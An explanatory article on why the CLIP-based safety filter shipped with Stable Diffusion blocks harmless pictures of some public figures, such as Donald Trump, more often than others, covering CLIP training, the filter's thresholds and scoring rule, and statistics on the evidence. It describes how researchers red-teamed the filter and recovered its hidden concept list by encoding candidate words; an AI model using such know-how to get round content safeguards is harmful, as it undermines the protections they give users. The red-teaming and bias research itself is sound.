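# Why CLIP-based image filters block harmless pictures of some public figures and not others

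## How does a CLIP-based safety filter decide what to block?

An image safety filter is software that checks a picture and either lets it through or blocks it. Developers attach such filters to image generators, which turn written prompts into pictures, mainly to block sexual or otherwise explicit material, usually labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"). Some of these filters use CLIP, a model released by OpenAI in January 2021 that represents pictures and texts as points in one shared space. A CLIP-based filter has a short list of forbidden concepts and blocks any picture whose point is too close to the point for one of those concepts.

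The best-known CLIP-based safety filter shipped with version 1 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. It can fail by passing explicit pictures or by blocking harmless ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless pictures it blocks, can differ depending on who is pictured. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) found that it blocked about half of the harmless pictures generated from a prompt naming Donald Trump, and none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's. The filter contains no list of names, so the difference must come from the pictures and the way CLIP represents them.

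### How CLIP matches pictures with texts

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. In the version of CLIP inside the Stable Diffusion filter, each embedding has 768 numbers. One can picture it as an arrow in a 768-dimensional space, called the latent space. The information is mostly in the arrow's direction. For example, the arrows for pictures of dogs point roughly one way, and those for pictures of cathedrals point another.

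The encoders learn these directions from pictures and captions that appear together on the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million such pairs. At each step, the encoders process a large batch of pairs, and the embedding of every picture is compared with the embedding of every caption in the batch. Training then adjusts both encoders slightly to increase the similarity between each picture and its own caption and reduce its similarity to the other captions.

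OpenAI's announcement of CLIP describes the training task as picking the text that accompanied an image out of 32,768 randomly sampled texts. A grid pairing 32,768 images with their texts has more than a billion cells, and only 32,768 of them hold true pairs. OpenAI first tried a model that predicts the caption from the image, but had difficulty scaling it up. It found the matching task four to ten times more efficient in small and medium-sized experiments.

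CLIP learns only from which text appeared with which picture, and nobody checks whether the text describes the picture. A caption may name a person or a mood, repeat a website's content warning, or make a joke. CLIP's encoders will learn to use any of these if it helps distinguish the true pair from mismatched ones.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v,

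cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries (first times first, second times second, and so on) and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. A small case in two dimensions shows how this works. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) stand at a right angle and have a similarity of 0. The scale runs from 1 for the same direction down to −1 for opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths means that only direction counts.

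### Why a word can serve as a detector

A CLIP-based filter can detect nudity without the thousands of pictures that people must label as explicit or harmless to train an ordinary detector. CLIP's training has pulled pictures towards the texts that accompany them, so the embedding of the word "nude" should already lie in the direction of pictures that show nudity. An engineer runs the word through the text encoder once and stores the resulting 768 numbers, and the filter measures how close each new picture's embedding is to them. The stored embedding is a linear classifier. Its 768 numbers are weights, which the filter multiplies by the corresponding numbers in the picture's embedding before adding up the results.

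OpenAI advertised CLIP's ability to sort images using written descriptions as one of its main attractions. To separate photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, one checks whether CLIP rates "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" as the better match for each picture. People applied the idea to explicit images well before Stable Diffusion came out. *LAION-400M* (2021), which describes an open collection of 400 million image and text pairs from the web, reports that the collection's makers used CLIP to tag NSFW pictures, and that fewer than 1% received the tag.

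When CLIP sorts dogs from cats, it compares each picture with both descriptions and picks the closer one. A safety filter with fixed thresholds instead measures how close a picture is to "nude" and blocks it if the score passes the threshold. It can therefore block a harmless picture that fits "a man beside a swimming pool" far better, because it never checks that description.

In OpenAI's own tests, CLIP was given a set of labels that included some degrading terms, such as "criminal" and "animal", and put about 32.3% of pictures of people aged 20 or under into the degrading categories. When the testers added the label "child", the figure fell to about 8.7%. That experiment used competing labels, so its numbers do not carry over to a threshold filter. It does show that CLIP can match pictures of people to a poor label simply because no suitable one is available, and the Stable Diffusion filter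 has no harmless labels at all.

OpenAI knew that CLIP's performance varies greatly with the categories one chooses. Its *Model Card* for CLIP, which describes the model's intended uses and limitations, puts any deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope because this variation creates a "high need for task specific testing".

### From the finished picture to the black square

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced an "AI-based Safety Classifier included by default" in the software package. According to Rando and colleagues, the developers had added it three days earlier. The classifier's code, which the company Hugging Face published as part of its Diffusers library, amounts to twenty similarity measurements and twenty subtractions, so the announcement is generous in crediting it with an understanding of "concepts and other factors".

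The generator, a separate model from the filter, first makes a picture from the user's prompt. It converts the prompt into numbers with a text encoder and uses those numbers to guide image generation. CompVis, the research group behind the generator, identifies the encoder in its *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* as the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14, the largest version of CLIP in common use at the time.

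The filter runs after the picture is finished. It rescales the picture's brightness and colour values to the range usual in CLIP's training data and passes them through an image encoder, which returns an embedding of 768 numbers. Rando and colleagues worked out from unmerged changes to the code that this encoder, like the one that reads the prompt, comes from CLIP ViT-L/14. The filter does not receive the prompt or the numbers that the generator derived from it. Bumblebee, a software library that contains an independent rewrite of the filter in another programming language, lists pixel values as the filter's only input.

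A name in the prompt can therefore affect the filter's decision only by changing the image the generator produces. Changing the name may change the build, clothes, pose and background as well as the face. Running a saved picture of Trump through the filter again without a prompt would give the same result.

The filter next compares the picture's embedding with three "special care" concepts: "young girl", "young child" and "little girl". Their thresholds are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.19. A match makes the following comparison stricter but does not block the picture by itself, so an ordinary picture of a child at a birthday party can pass.

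That comparison is with the 17 unsafe concepts, each of which has its own threshold. All 17 refer to nudity or sex, and none concerns violence or gore. The thresholds that Rando and colleagues list lie close together:

| Threshold | Number of unsafe concepts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1 | "sexual" |
| 0.19 | 9 | "nude", "naked", "nsfw", "uncensored", "explicit content" |
| 0.20 | 1 | "areola" |
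| 0.21 | 5 | "sex", "18+", "naked breast" |
| 0.22 | 1 | a phrase for a naked child |

Some of these concepts name things a camera could record. Others, such as "nsfw", "uncensored" and "18+", are labels people attach to material, so it is much less obvious what a picture near "uncensored" should look like.

Thresholds this far below 1 are normal for CLIP, whose similarities between pictures and texts fall in a narrow band at the low end of the scale. A cosine of 0.22 corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees and a cosine of 0.18 to about 80, so a picture can count as a match for a concept even when their embeddings are nearly at right angles.

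If the picture's score exceeds the threshold for even one unsafe concept, the filter replaces the picture with a black square of the same size. The user gets a message that potential NSFW content "was detected in one or more images", advising them to try a different prompt or seed (the random number the generator starts from). The message does not identify the concept responsible. The code computes all 17 scores and records which were too high, but it returns only the pictures and a yes or no for each.

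In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022), an engineer who had worked on content moderation, describes how she wanted a picture of dolphins for a blog post and received a black square. She could conclude only that the picture's embedding had come too close to one of 17 sexual terms.

### The scoring rule

The code computes a score for each unsafe concept:

score = round(similarity − threshold + adjustment, 3)

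The code rounds each score to three decimals and turns the picture black if any score is greater than zero. The adjustment starts at 0 for every picture and rises to 0.01 if the picture matches any of the three special care concepts. A picture that matches all three still gets 0.01. Adding 0.01 to each score has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01.

The concept "nude" has a threshold of 0.19. A picture with a similarity of 0.194 scores 0.004, and the filter blocks it. A picture with a similarity of 0.186 scores −0.004 and passes, unless it matches one of the other 16 concepts. If that second picture has also matched "young child", its score becomes 0.186 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.006, and the filter blocks it. The two pictures' similarities differ by 0.008, or about half a degree of angle. The filter replaces every blocked picture with the same black square, so the output doesn't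 show whether a picture scored just above zero or was flagrantly pornographic.

The pseudocode in the appendix to the paper by Rando and colleagues reverses the special care condition. It sets the adjustment to 0 when the picture matches a special care concept and to 0.01 when it does not. A filter built from this pseudocode would be stricter with pictures of adults than with pictures of children, and it would black out the picture at 0.186 only when no child seemed to be in it. The paper's main text describes the mechanism correctly, and the Hugging Face and Bumblebee code both match it. A comment in the Bumblebee code reads "Use a lower threshold if an image has any sensitive concept". The error does not affect the paper's experiments, which ran the real filter.

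An image also "matches" a special care concept just by being close to it in CLIP's latent space. Rando and colleagues show two abstract images, shared by a Twitter user, that matched a special care concept and were close enough to "nude" for the filter to block them. Neither image showed a child or any other person.

Rounding can change the result for a picture just above the threshold. A picture with a similarity of 0.1903 to "nude" exceeds the threshold by 0.0003, which rounds to zero, so it passes. Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py*, a later version of the code, contains a second routine for another file format in which the programmers switched the rounding off. That routine and Bumblebee, which does not round either, would both block the picture. This will rarely matter because rounding affects only scores less than half a thousandth above the threshold, but two programs described as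 running "the Stable Diffusion filter" can give different results for a borderline picture.

The filter blocks a picture that is even slightly too close to any one of its 17 concepts, however far it is from the other 16. Each concept is therefore a separate chance for a false positive. The harmless pictures of Trump that Rando and colleagues reproduce had all crossed the threshold for "nsfw", which alone would have been enough to block them.

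People set the thresholds by judgment. According to a comment in the Hugging Face code, developers can raise the starting value of the adjustment to get a stronger filter, "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images". The programmers clearly understood this general trade-off, but the comment doesn't mention that the risk might be higher for pictures of some people than for pictures of others.

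### The hidden list

When the filter came out, users could not read its list of concepts. The developers published the 20 embeddings and their thresholds but not the words behind them, and a person cannot tell what an embedding represents by reading its 768 numbers. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a passage written for the generator's model card, natolambert explained that the concepts were "intentionally hidden" to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The developers gave Rando and colleagues a different but compatible reason, that they wanted to spare users from explicit content.

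The same passage describes the filter as comparing the "class probability" of each harmful concept with a "hand-engineered weight". "Hand-engineered weight" is accurate, since the weights are thresholds that someone set by hand. But "class probability" is misleading, because the code calculates no probabilities and a reader might think the filter compares harmful descriptions with harmless ones.

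The filter's concepts did not stay secret for long, because CLIP's text encoder is public and anyone can encode a candidate word and check whether the result matches a stored embedding. Rando and colleagues did this with lists of common English words, body parts and obscenities, which took about a minute on a graphics processor that can be rented for under a dollar. They recovered 15 of the 17 unsafe concepts and two of the three special care concepts exactly, and found close matches for the rest.

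After Rando and colleagues released their paper, someone pointed them to a plain list of the filter's concepts in an online repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that assembled the generator's training data. No page linked to the repository, and the Stable Diffusion developers had not mentioned it when asked directly about the hidden concepts. The list confirmed the reconstruction and included the words missing from it. It also contains five special care concepts, while the filter uses three, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

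The filter's concepts, thresholds and rule have all been open to inspection since October 2022, but the filter had no model card when Rando and colleagues examined it. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, which appeared later, repeats OpenAI's warnings about bias in CLIP but has only the words "More information needed" under testing data, metrics and results. It gives no false positive rate for pictures of people in general or of any one person.

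## What did the test with Donald Trump's name find, and how strong is it?

Rando and colleagues found the Trump result by accident. Their paper is mainly about explicit pictures that get past the Stable Diffusion filter, but a short appendix covers harmless pictures that it blocks. They got black squares when they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Trump in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, which is not a sexual request. Across different seeds, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. They then ran a name-swap test, changing only the person named in the prompt. The filter blocked nothing when they replaced "Donald Trump" with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman".

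The blocked pictures of Trump that the researchers reproduce as examples are not explicit. Besides "nsfw", some of them came close to "uncensored" and "18+". The researchers do not say whether all eight blocked pictures were harmless, and Stable Diffusion can draw nudity that nobody asked for. If two of the eight contained nudity, the false positive rate would be 6 out of 13 harmless pictures, or 46%, instead of 53%.

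Rando and colleagues conclude that surprising associations inside CLIP "can lead to fairness and bias issues". In one sense this follows from the filter's design, since it blocks a picture only when CLIP places it near an unsafe concept. It is much harder to tell what in the pictures of Trump led CLIP to place them near one.

### What 15 pictures can establish

The filter blocked 8 of the 15 pictures, or about half, but 15 pictures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The exact 95% interval runs from about 27% to 79%. If the true rate were 27%, only about one in 40 tests of this size would have eight or more pictures blocked. If it were 79%, eight or fewer would be equally rare.

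The comparison with the other names is incomplete because the researchers do not say how many pictures they made for each substitute. Suppose they made 15 of Biden. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split at least this lopsided would be if the name made no difference. In that case, any 8 of the 30 pictures would be equally likely to be the blocked ones. There are 5,852,925 ways to choose 8 pictures from 30, and all 8 come from Trump's 15 in only 6,435 of them, a probability of 0.0011. Adding the equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.0022, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

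With fewer pictures per substitute, the evidence weakens quickly:

| Pictures of one substitute, none blocked | Highest true rate in the 95% interval | p-value against 8 of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 46% | 0.046 |
| 15 | 22% | 0.002 |

Six is the smallest number that brings the p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the four substitutes are combined, two pictures of each are enough, because comparing Trump's 8 out of 15 with 0 out of 8 gives a p-value of about 0.02. Combining them is a reasonable way to test whether Trump's name raises the rate above the group's, but it cannot show that Trump's rate differs from Biden's in particular.

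A run with no blocked pictures also doesn't mean the true block rate is zero. If the filter blocked one Biden picture in ten, all 15 attempts would still get through about a fifth of the time (0.9 to the power of 15 is 0.21). The difference between Trump and the others is probably real, but its size isn't known precisely.

### A case found by chance

These calculations account only for chance variation between random seeds. They assume that the researchers chose the prompt and then counted the black squares, but the researchers noticed some black squares first and then investigated. People who try many prompts will eventually get an odd result, and they write up the odd results rather than the ordinary ones.

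Luck alone is still a poor explanation for eight blocked pictures. If the true rate for this prompt were 10%, eight or more out of 15 would be blocked in about one of every 30,000 runs, so the researchers would have had to try a very large number of prompts to get this result by chance. A milder problem is that the 15 attempts may include the blocked pictures that first caught their attention, which would inflate the rate. Leaving out two such pictures gives 6 out of 13. Compared with 0 out of 15 for a substitute, the p-value would still be about 0.005.

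The chance discovery matters more for how far the result generalises. Nobody drew Trump's name at random from a list of public figures, so we can't tell whether he is one of a handful of people whose pictures the filter blocks unusually often or one of thousands. The test also used only one generator, one filter and one prompt, which was about a swimming pool. Rando and colleagues write that pictures of Trump in general lie close to "nsfw", but a test with Trump in a suit behind a lectern might have produced no black squares.

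Rando and colleagues say they did not attempt an exhaustive evaluation. They presented the paper as a poster at a workshop on machine learning safety. In the appendix, they point out a fault and invite others to look for more, as one would expect at such a workshop.

Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, provides a rough baseline for judging how unusual a 53% blocking rate is. Stöckl used the dictionary definitions of 26,204 nouns as prompts and made ten pictures from each. The filter blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures, or 1.76%. Some of those blocks were correct, since the list included obscene terms, but the filter also blocked pictures for "system clock".

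*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) reports that, among harmless photographs, the filter wrongly blocked 1.1% of a set without people, and 1.2% and 4.7% of two sets with people. Few of these pictures would have shown anyone in a swimsuit, so they are a generous comparison. The pool prompt with other names is the better baseline, but the number of pictures for it is missing.

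*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) describes using other classifiers to identify inappropriate pictures because of this filter's "high false positive rate".

### What might set the pictures of Trump apart

The four substitutes rule out some simple explanations. The pool and the swimsuit cannot be enough by themselves to trigger the filter, because all five prompts contained them. Fame cannot be enough either, since Biden and Cruz are famous too.

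Biden is the most useful comparison because, like Trump, he is an elderly white man who has been president of the United States. Age in itself is unlikely to explain a difference between them, since Biden is almost four years older. Leu and colleagues did find a slightly higher false positive rate for photographs of people aged 65 or over than for those aged 30 to 64 (5.8% against 4.0%), but the older group had only 223 photographs, of which the filter blocked 13. If the difference between the two men is real, it is a person-level disparity, meaning a difference in false positive rate between individuals rather than demographic groups.

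Several explanations remain. CLIP may respond to Trump himself, to his build, or to the style in which the generator draws him. The generator may also draw him with more bare skin or crop the picture differently. More than one of these could affect the same picture.

CLIP can certainly recognise Trump. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for individual units inside CLIP models that respond to particular people. Trump was the only person for whom they found such a unit in every CLIP model they examined. The unit responds strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and also to his political symbols. So the filter's image encoder very probably recognises Trump, even in swimming trunks. But this would bring the picture closer to "nsfw" only if CLIP had also learned some link between him and that label.

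The filter may instead be responding to bare skin. Leu and colleagues found that many of the photographs of children it wrongly blocked showed babies who were naked or in nappies. If Stable Diffusion tends to draw Trump bare-chested and Biden in a shirt, the filter could treat the two men differently without CLIP recognising either of them.

Framing could have a similar effect. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) measures exposed skin in a generated picture as

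exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

where each term is an area in pixels. Cropping a picture at the waist removes the swimming trunks from the denominator, so the exposure rises although the man is wearing the same clothes. A picture cropped this way might also look to CLIP more like a picture of a naked man. Nobody has published such measurements for the swimming-pool pictures. Rando and colleagues reproduce none of the pictures of Biden, Cruz or the unnamed man and woman, so readers cannot even compare them by eye. They also don't say whether they used the same seeds for every name, which would have helped to keep the compositions similar.

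The concepts reported for the pictures of Trump are weak evidence against bare skin as the main reason the filter blocked them. The researchers list "nsfw", "uncensored" and "18+", which are all general labels. They do not list "nude" or "naked", although both have the same threshold as "nsfw". If the filter were reacting mainly to exposed skin, those two would probably appear as well. The evidence is weak because CLIP may give some words higher scores than others for almost any picture, and the researchers list matches only for the pictures they reproduce.

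Picture style is hard to dismiss as an explanation, because the filter blocked two abstract images in the same appendix. One was close to "nude", and the other, which Hannu Töyrylä had also shared on Twitter, was close to both "nude" and "vagina". Neither involved a face, a famous name or real skin, which leaves only shapes, colours and textures to explain the blocks.

Leu and colleagues found something similar with food when they hid random parts of each photograph and measured how the filter's result changed. In some wrongly blocked pictures, the decisive area was a sausage, a banana or the hole in a doughnut. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity (2024)* reports a stylistic bias in three NSFW classifiers, though its test pictures were artistic nudes. The way Stable Diffusion depicts Trump's skin, hair or body shape could therefore raise his score. The published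 evidence is not enough to separate these possibilities from recognition of his face.

The test also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the generator. An interview in CVPR Daily, a newsletter for a computer vision conference, mentions that the harmless prompt "Asian woman" might unexpectedly produce a picture that gets blocked. The researchers interviewed aimed to fix this by steering the generator away from nudity, without changing the filter. In such cases, the filter may be correctly blocking an explicit picture that the user didn't ask for. The examples from the Trump test are not explicit, but the generator may still have pushed them closer to the filter's threshold.

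### Later tests with other names

Nobody appears to have repeated the swimming-pool test. The closest later experiment is in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* by Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024). They made 100 pictures for each of nine film and music stars and ran them through the Stable Diffusion filter. To make each picture, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 3,400 steps until CLIP's embedding of the picture was close to its embedding of the star's name, rather than using an ordinary image generator.

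The filter flagged 94 of the pictures for Dakota Johnson, 88 for Jennifer Lopez, 80 for Demi Lovato and 60 for Zendaya. For the other five names the count ranged from 7 (George Clooney) to 22 (Leonardo DiCaprio). So the number of blocked pictures can vary greatly from person to person, and Trump is not the only public figure whose name leads to many.

These counts are not false positive rates, because some of the pictures may have been explicit. The method also pushes a picture towards whatever CLIP associates with a name, which makes strong associations easy to find. Kazemi and colleagues warn that what they observed may not appear in ordinary use of CLIP. None of the nine were politicians.

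Their experiment gives better evidence about the role of the model that makes the pictures. When they replaced OpenAI's CLIP in that role with a version trained on a different web collection, and kept the same names and filter, the count for Lopez fell from 88 to 19 and the count for Brad Pitt rose from 9 to 25. A comparison between two people can evidently depend heavily on which model makes the pictures, and this may also be true of the comparison between Trump and Biden.

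*PC^2* (2026) tests the same filter on 207 harmless pictures of political figures, but it sets the thresholds to block a fixed share of the pictures and doesn't report results for individual politicians.

A larger comparison would be fairly easy to run. Rando and colleagues published a notebook that shows which concepts a picture matches. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts, contains more than 65,000 pictures whose prompts include "Donald Trump" and more than 48,000 whose prompts include "Joe Biden". But users chose those prompts, and some asked for politicians "arrested in handcuffs" or "as Gollum with hair". A difference in blocking rates could reflect what users asked to see each man doing, so a proper repeat would need new pictures made from matched prompts.

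## Why would CLIP place a famous person near a sexual concept?

CLIP learns people's faces and their reputations from the same captions. If the text around a politician's pictures often includes insults, crude jokes or content warnings, those words help CLIP match the pictures with their captions, so training moves the pictures closer to those words. This is the obvious explanation for the harmless pictures of Trump that CLIP placed near "nsfw". Good evidence supports most of its steps in general, but researchers have not tested it on Trump.

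### How captions create associations

OpenAI collected CLIP's training pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 terms. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and OpenAI added the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Many of those titles must have been the names of famous people. Each term could contribute up to 20,000 pairs. One of the collection's makers, quoted in *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), said the texts were usually a picture's title joined to its description.

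During training, CLIP converts the similarities between a picture and all the captions in a batch into probabilities. For picture i and caption j,

p(j | i) = exp(m · cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(m · cos(uᵢ, vₖ))

where the sum runs over every caption k in the batch and m is a multiplier that CLIP also learns, with a maximum of 100. Training raises the probability of the true caption, and does the same for each caption's true picture. The push away from wrong captions is strongest for those that CLIP rates as likely.

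In theory, a perfectly trained model of this kind would reach

m · (similarity of picture x and text t) = log [ P(x, t) / (P(x) P(t)) ] + constant

where P(x, t) is how often the picture and the text occur together, and P(x) P(t) is how often they would do so if people paired pictures and texts at random. Suppose that one picture in 10,000 on the web has the caption "nsfw", but one in 1,000 of a certain politician's pictures does. The ratio is ten times higher for his pictures, so with m at 100 their similarity to "nsfw" would be higher by log(10)/100, or 0.023. That is more than twice the 0.01 by which the filter tightens its thresholds for pictures of children. Real captions are longer and real training is imperfect, so the figure gives only an idea of the size. But an association could evidently form even if 999 out of 1,000 of the politician's pictures had no such label.

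Whether the association spreads to the other 999 depends on what the labelled pictures show. CLIP can tie the label to nudity if the pictures contain it. But if people attach the label to ordinary pictures, as a joke or to attract clicks, CLIP can only tie it to whatever those pictures share, such as the man's face. Birhane and colleagues found a category of such mismatches in LAION-400M, in which harmless pictures had captions containing obscene tags, often alongside a description of the picture.

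### How well CLIP recognises people

CLIP can associate a face with a person's reputation only if it can recognise the person. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating CLIP*, using 8,000 photographs of celebrities and lists of possible names. ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP in the Stable Diffusion filter, picked the right name out of 100 for 59.2% of the photographs, compared with 1% by chance. It was right for 43.3% with 1,000 names and 42.2% with 2,000. It was the most accurate of the four versions tested. Systems built to recognise celebrities are more accurate, but OpenAI had not trained CLIP to identify anyone.

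*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) showed more directly that this ability comes from captions. The researchers started with a collection of 2.8 million image-caption pairs in which people's names had already been replaced with general words such as "actor". They then added pictures of 100 celebrities with captions that named them, and trained 18 CLIP models on different versions of the collection, with between 1 and 75 pictures of each celebrity.

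To test a model, the researchers gave it up to 30 other photographs of a person, 1,000 possible names and 21 phrasings such as "a photo of" followed by the name. They counted the person as recognised if the model chose the right name most often for at least one phrasing. The models recognised more than 95% of the celebrities when trained on 75 pictures of each, and about two thirds when trained on ten. One type of model recognised a quarter of them after training on a single picture of each. The models recognised fewer than 1.8% of a second group of 100 celebrities, whose pictures the researchers had left out of the training data.

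The researchers controlled which names went into the training data, so this is evidence of cause. They also tested models that other people had trained on LAION-400M. One of these, again a ViT-L/14, recognised three out of five people who appeared in only 25 to 50 of the 400 million pictures. A serving US president would have had far more pictures than that in any large collection from the web.

### The Trump neuron

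Goh and colleagues found a unit for Trump in every CLIP model they examined. This unit is an artificial neuron, whose output rises or falls with what a picture contains. The image encoder represents most of the people CLIP recognises with a combination of several neurons, not a dedicated one. Goh and colleagues suggest that dedicated neurons tend to form for people who appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions.

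OpenAI gathered CLIP's training data in 2019, when Trump was president, and Goh and colleagues think that data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. Timing might also explain part of the difference between Trump and Biden. Biden was not yet president, so CLIP may have had far fewer captions about him from which to learn any associations.

To find out what the Trump neuron responds to, the researchers collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. They sorted the images into categories by hand, without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. Among images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as his vice-president, Mike Pence, and his former adviser Steve Bannon.

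Some images, including those connected with black and gay rights, pushed the neuron's activation below zero. The labelled set had only four of these, so the researchers took another 20 from an image search and got the same result. The neuron evidently responds to Trump's place in American politics as well as his appearance. Goh and colleagues point out that strong reactions to a public figure may influence captions regardless of what else a picture shows.

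They also found a "toxic" neuron that responds to both hate speech and sexual content. This suggests one way a political picture could end up near "nsfw" without showing nudity. If pictures of Trump activated the toxic neuron because people often post them with abuse, their embeddings might shift in the same direction as those of pornographic pictures. But they showed no link between the two neurons and did not report how the toxic neuron responds to pictures of Trump.

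The researchers did describe a method that could test for a link between the Trump neuron and a label. They approximate the match between a picture and a text as a sum over neurons:

match ≈ Σₖ aₖ wₖ

where aₖ is how strongly the picture activates neuron k and wₖ is a weight that depends only on the text. (The full formula also divides by the lengths of the two vectors.) If the Trump neuron had a positive weight for the text "nsfw", then recognising Trump would by itself raise a picture's score for that concept. Goh and colleagues used the method on phrases about emotions and found some disturbing links. For "I feel confident", for example, one of the contributing neurons detected overweight people, and for "I feel pressured" one detected Asian culture. There seems to be no published weight for Trump and "nsfw".

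The study's findings may also not apply to the filter's encoder, ViT-L/14. The study concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder has a different design. Agarwal and colleagues found evidence that ViT-L/14 recognises celebrities, but this does not show that it uses a single neuron for any of them.

OpenAI warned developers about associations of this kind 17 months before Stable Diffusion and its filter appeared. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's March 2021 research summary, predicts that CLIP's associations will probably remain in systems built on it, and that many biased behaviours "may be difficult to anticipate".

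### Pictures made to match a name

The inversion study by Kazemi and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to measuring sexual associations with named people in CLIP. For each name, they searched for the picture x that maximises

cos(V(A(x)), T(name)) + Reg(x)

where V is the image encoder and T the text encoder. A stands for random shifts, rotations, colour changes and noise, which stop the search from settling on a pixel pattern that fools CLIP only when nothing moves. Reg penalises pictures that look like static.

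Besides OpenAI's model, which was a smaller version of CLIP than the filter's, the researchers used two models of the same architecture that had learned from other collections, LAION-2B, with about two billion pairs, and LAION-400M. These are the numbers of pictures that the Stable Diffusion filter flagged out of 100 for each name:

| Name | Sex | OpenAI's data | LAION-2B | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
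| Dakota Johnson | F | 94 | 43 | 53 |
| Jennifer Lopez | F | 88 | 19 | 32 |
| Demi Lovato | F | 80 | 11 | 29 |
| Zendaya | F | 60 | 7 | 20 |
| Jennifer Aniston | F | 9 | 6 | 50 |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | M | 22 | 1 | 4 |
| Johnny Depp | M | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Brad Pitt | M | 9 | 25 | 19 |
| George Clooney | M | 7 | 2 | 3 |

With the model trained on OpenAI's data, the filter flagged 66% of the women's pictures and 14% of the men's. The women's rate was 17% with LAION-2B and 37% with LAION-400M, while the men's was about 11% with both. Aniston is the clearest exception among the women, with only 9 flagged pictures under OpenAI's data but 50 under LAION-400M. Since the names and the architecture stayed the same, the differences between models must come from the training, most likely from the data. The difference between the sexes is less certain than the 900 pictures suggest, because they cover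 only nine people. A rank test that counts each person once gives a p-value of about 0.07 for OpenAI's model.

The figures may also fall from OpenAI's column to the other two because the filter's own encoder learned from OpenAI's data. It may be better at detecting content in pictures from a model trained on the same data, and so may miss some of the sexual content in pictures from the LAION models.

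The method can also produce flagged pictures from text with no apparent sexual association. Kazemi and colleagues tried the prompt "A beautiful landscape" three times, and the filter flagged all three pictures. The words closest to the prompt in CLIP's latent space were all harmless, but several of the words closest to the finished picture were not. The low counts for most of the men might therefore reflect little more than the method's background rate.

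As a check, the researchers took an ordinary photograph of Dakota Johnson from the internet and found several sexual terms among the 200 words closest to its embedding. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 1,900 of the 11,913 words they searched came only from lists of obscenities, insults and body parts, so 200 words picked at random would include about 32 of these. The researchers report no comparison with a photograph of anyone else.

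The innocent words near the photograph include "ana" in second place, "jamie" in fourth and "fifty" further down. Johnson's best-known role is Ana Steele in the erotic film *Fifty Shades of Grey*, opposite Jamie Dornan. CLIP seems to have recognised her from the photograph and connected her with the film, which probably explains at least some of the sexual terms. Accurate captions can produce an association like this.

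### False captions that score well

CLIP can also rate a false caption above a true one. Birhane and colleagues gave it Barack Obama's official portrait from 2012 with two captions. One described the picture as the portrait of a former president of the United States. The other called him the "first ever illegal president" and repeated the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya rather than Hawaii. The false caption scored above 0.3, and the accurate one scored below 0.3.

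They did the same with a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins in front of an American flag. The caption describing "a portrait of an astronaut" with the flag scored 0.28, while the one describing "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31.

Neither comparison is quite fair, because the worse caption is also the more specific one. Collins is smiling and wearing an orange jumpsuit, and the first caption mentions neither. "A smiling astronaut in an orange jumpsuit" might have scored higher than both. In Obama's case, dozens of men could be "a former president", but the Kenya story is about only one of them. CLIP may have given the false caption a high score because that caption identifies him so well. That would still show that the story is part of how CLIP represents Obama, since training rewards CLIP for learning what people write about him, true or not.

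Birhane and colleagues chose 0.3 as the cutoff because the makers of LAION-400M had used CLIP to select their data and dropped every image-caption pair that scored below 0.3. If the astronaut's photo had appeared on the web with both captions, the pair with the housewife caption would have been kept and the pair with the astronaut caption dropped. A model trained on LAION-400M can therefore pick up some of the original CLIP's associations through the examples CLIP selected. Birhane and colleagues say they present these two cases to show how easily such cases can be found, not as measurements, and they invite readers to try others.

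### Tracing associations back to the data

CLIP starts training with random weights, so its associations can come only from the data and the training procedure. OpenAI has never released the data, so researchers have had to use LAION-400M as a stand-in.

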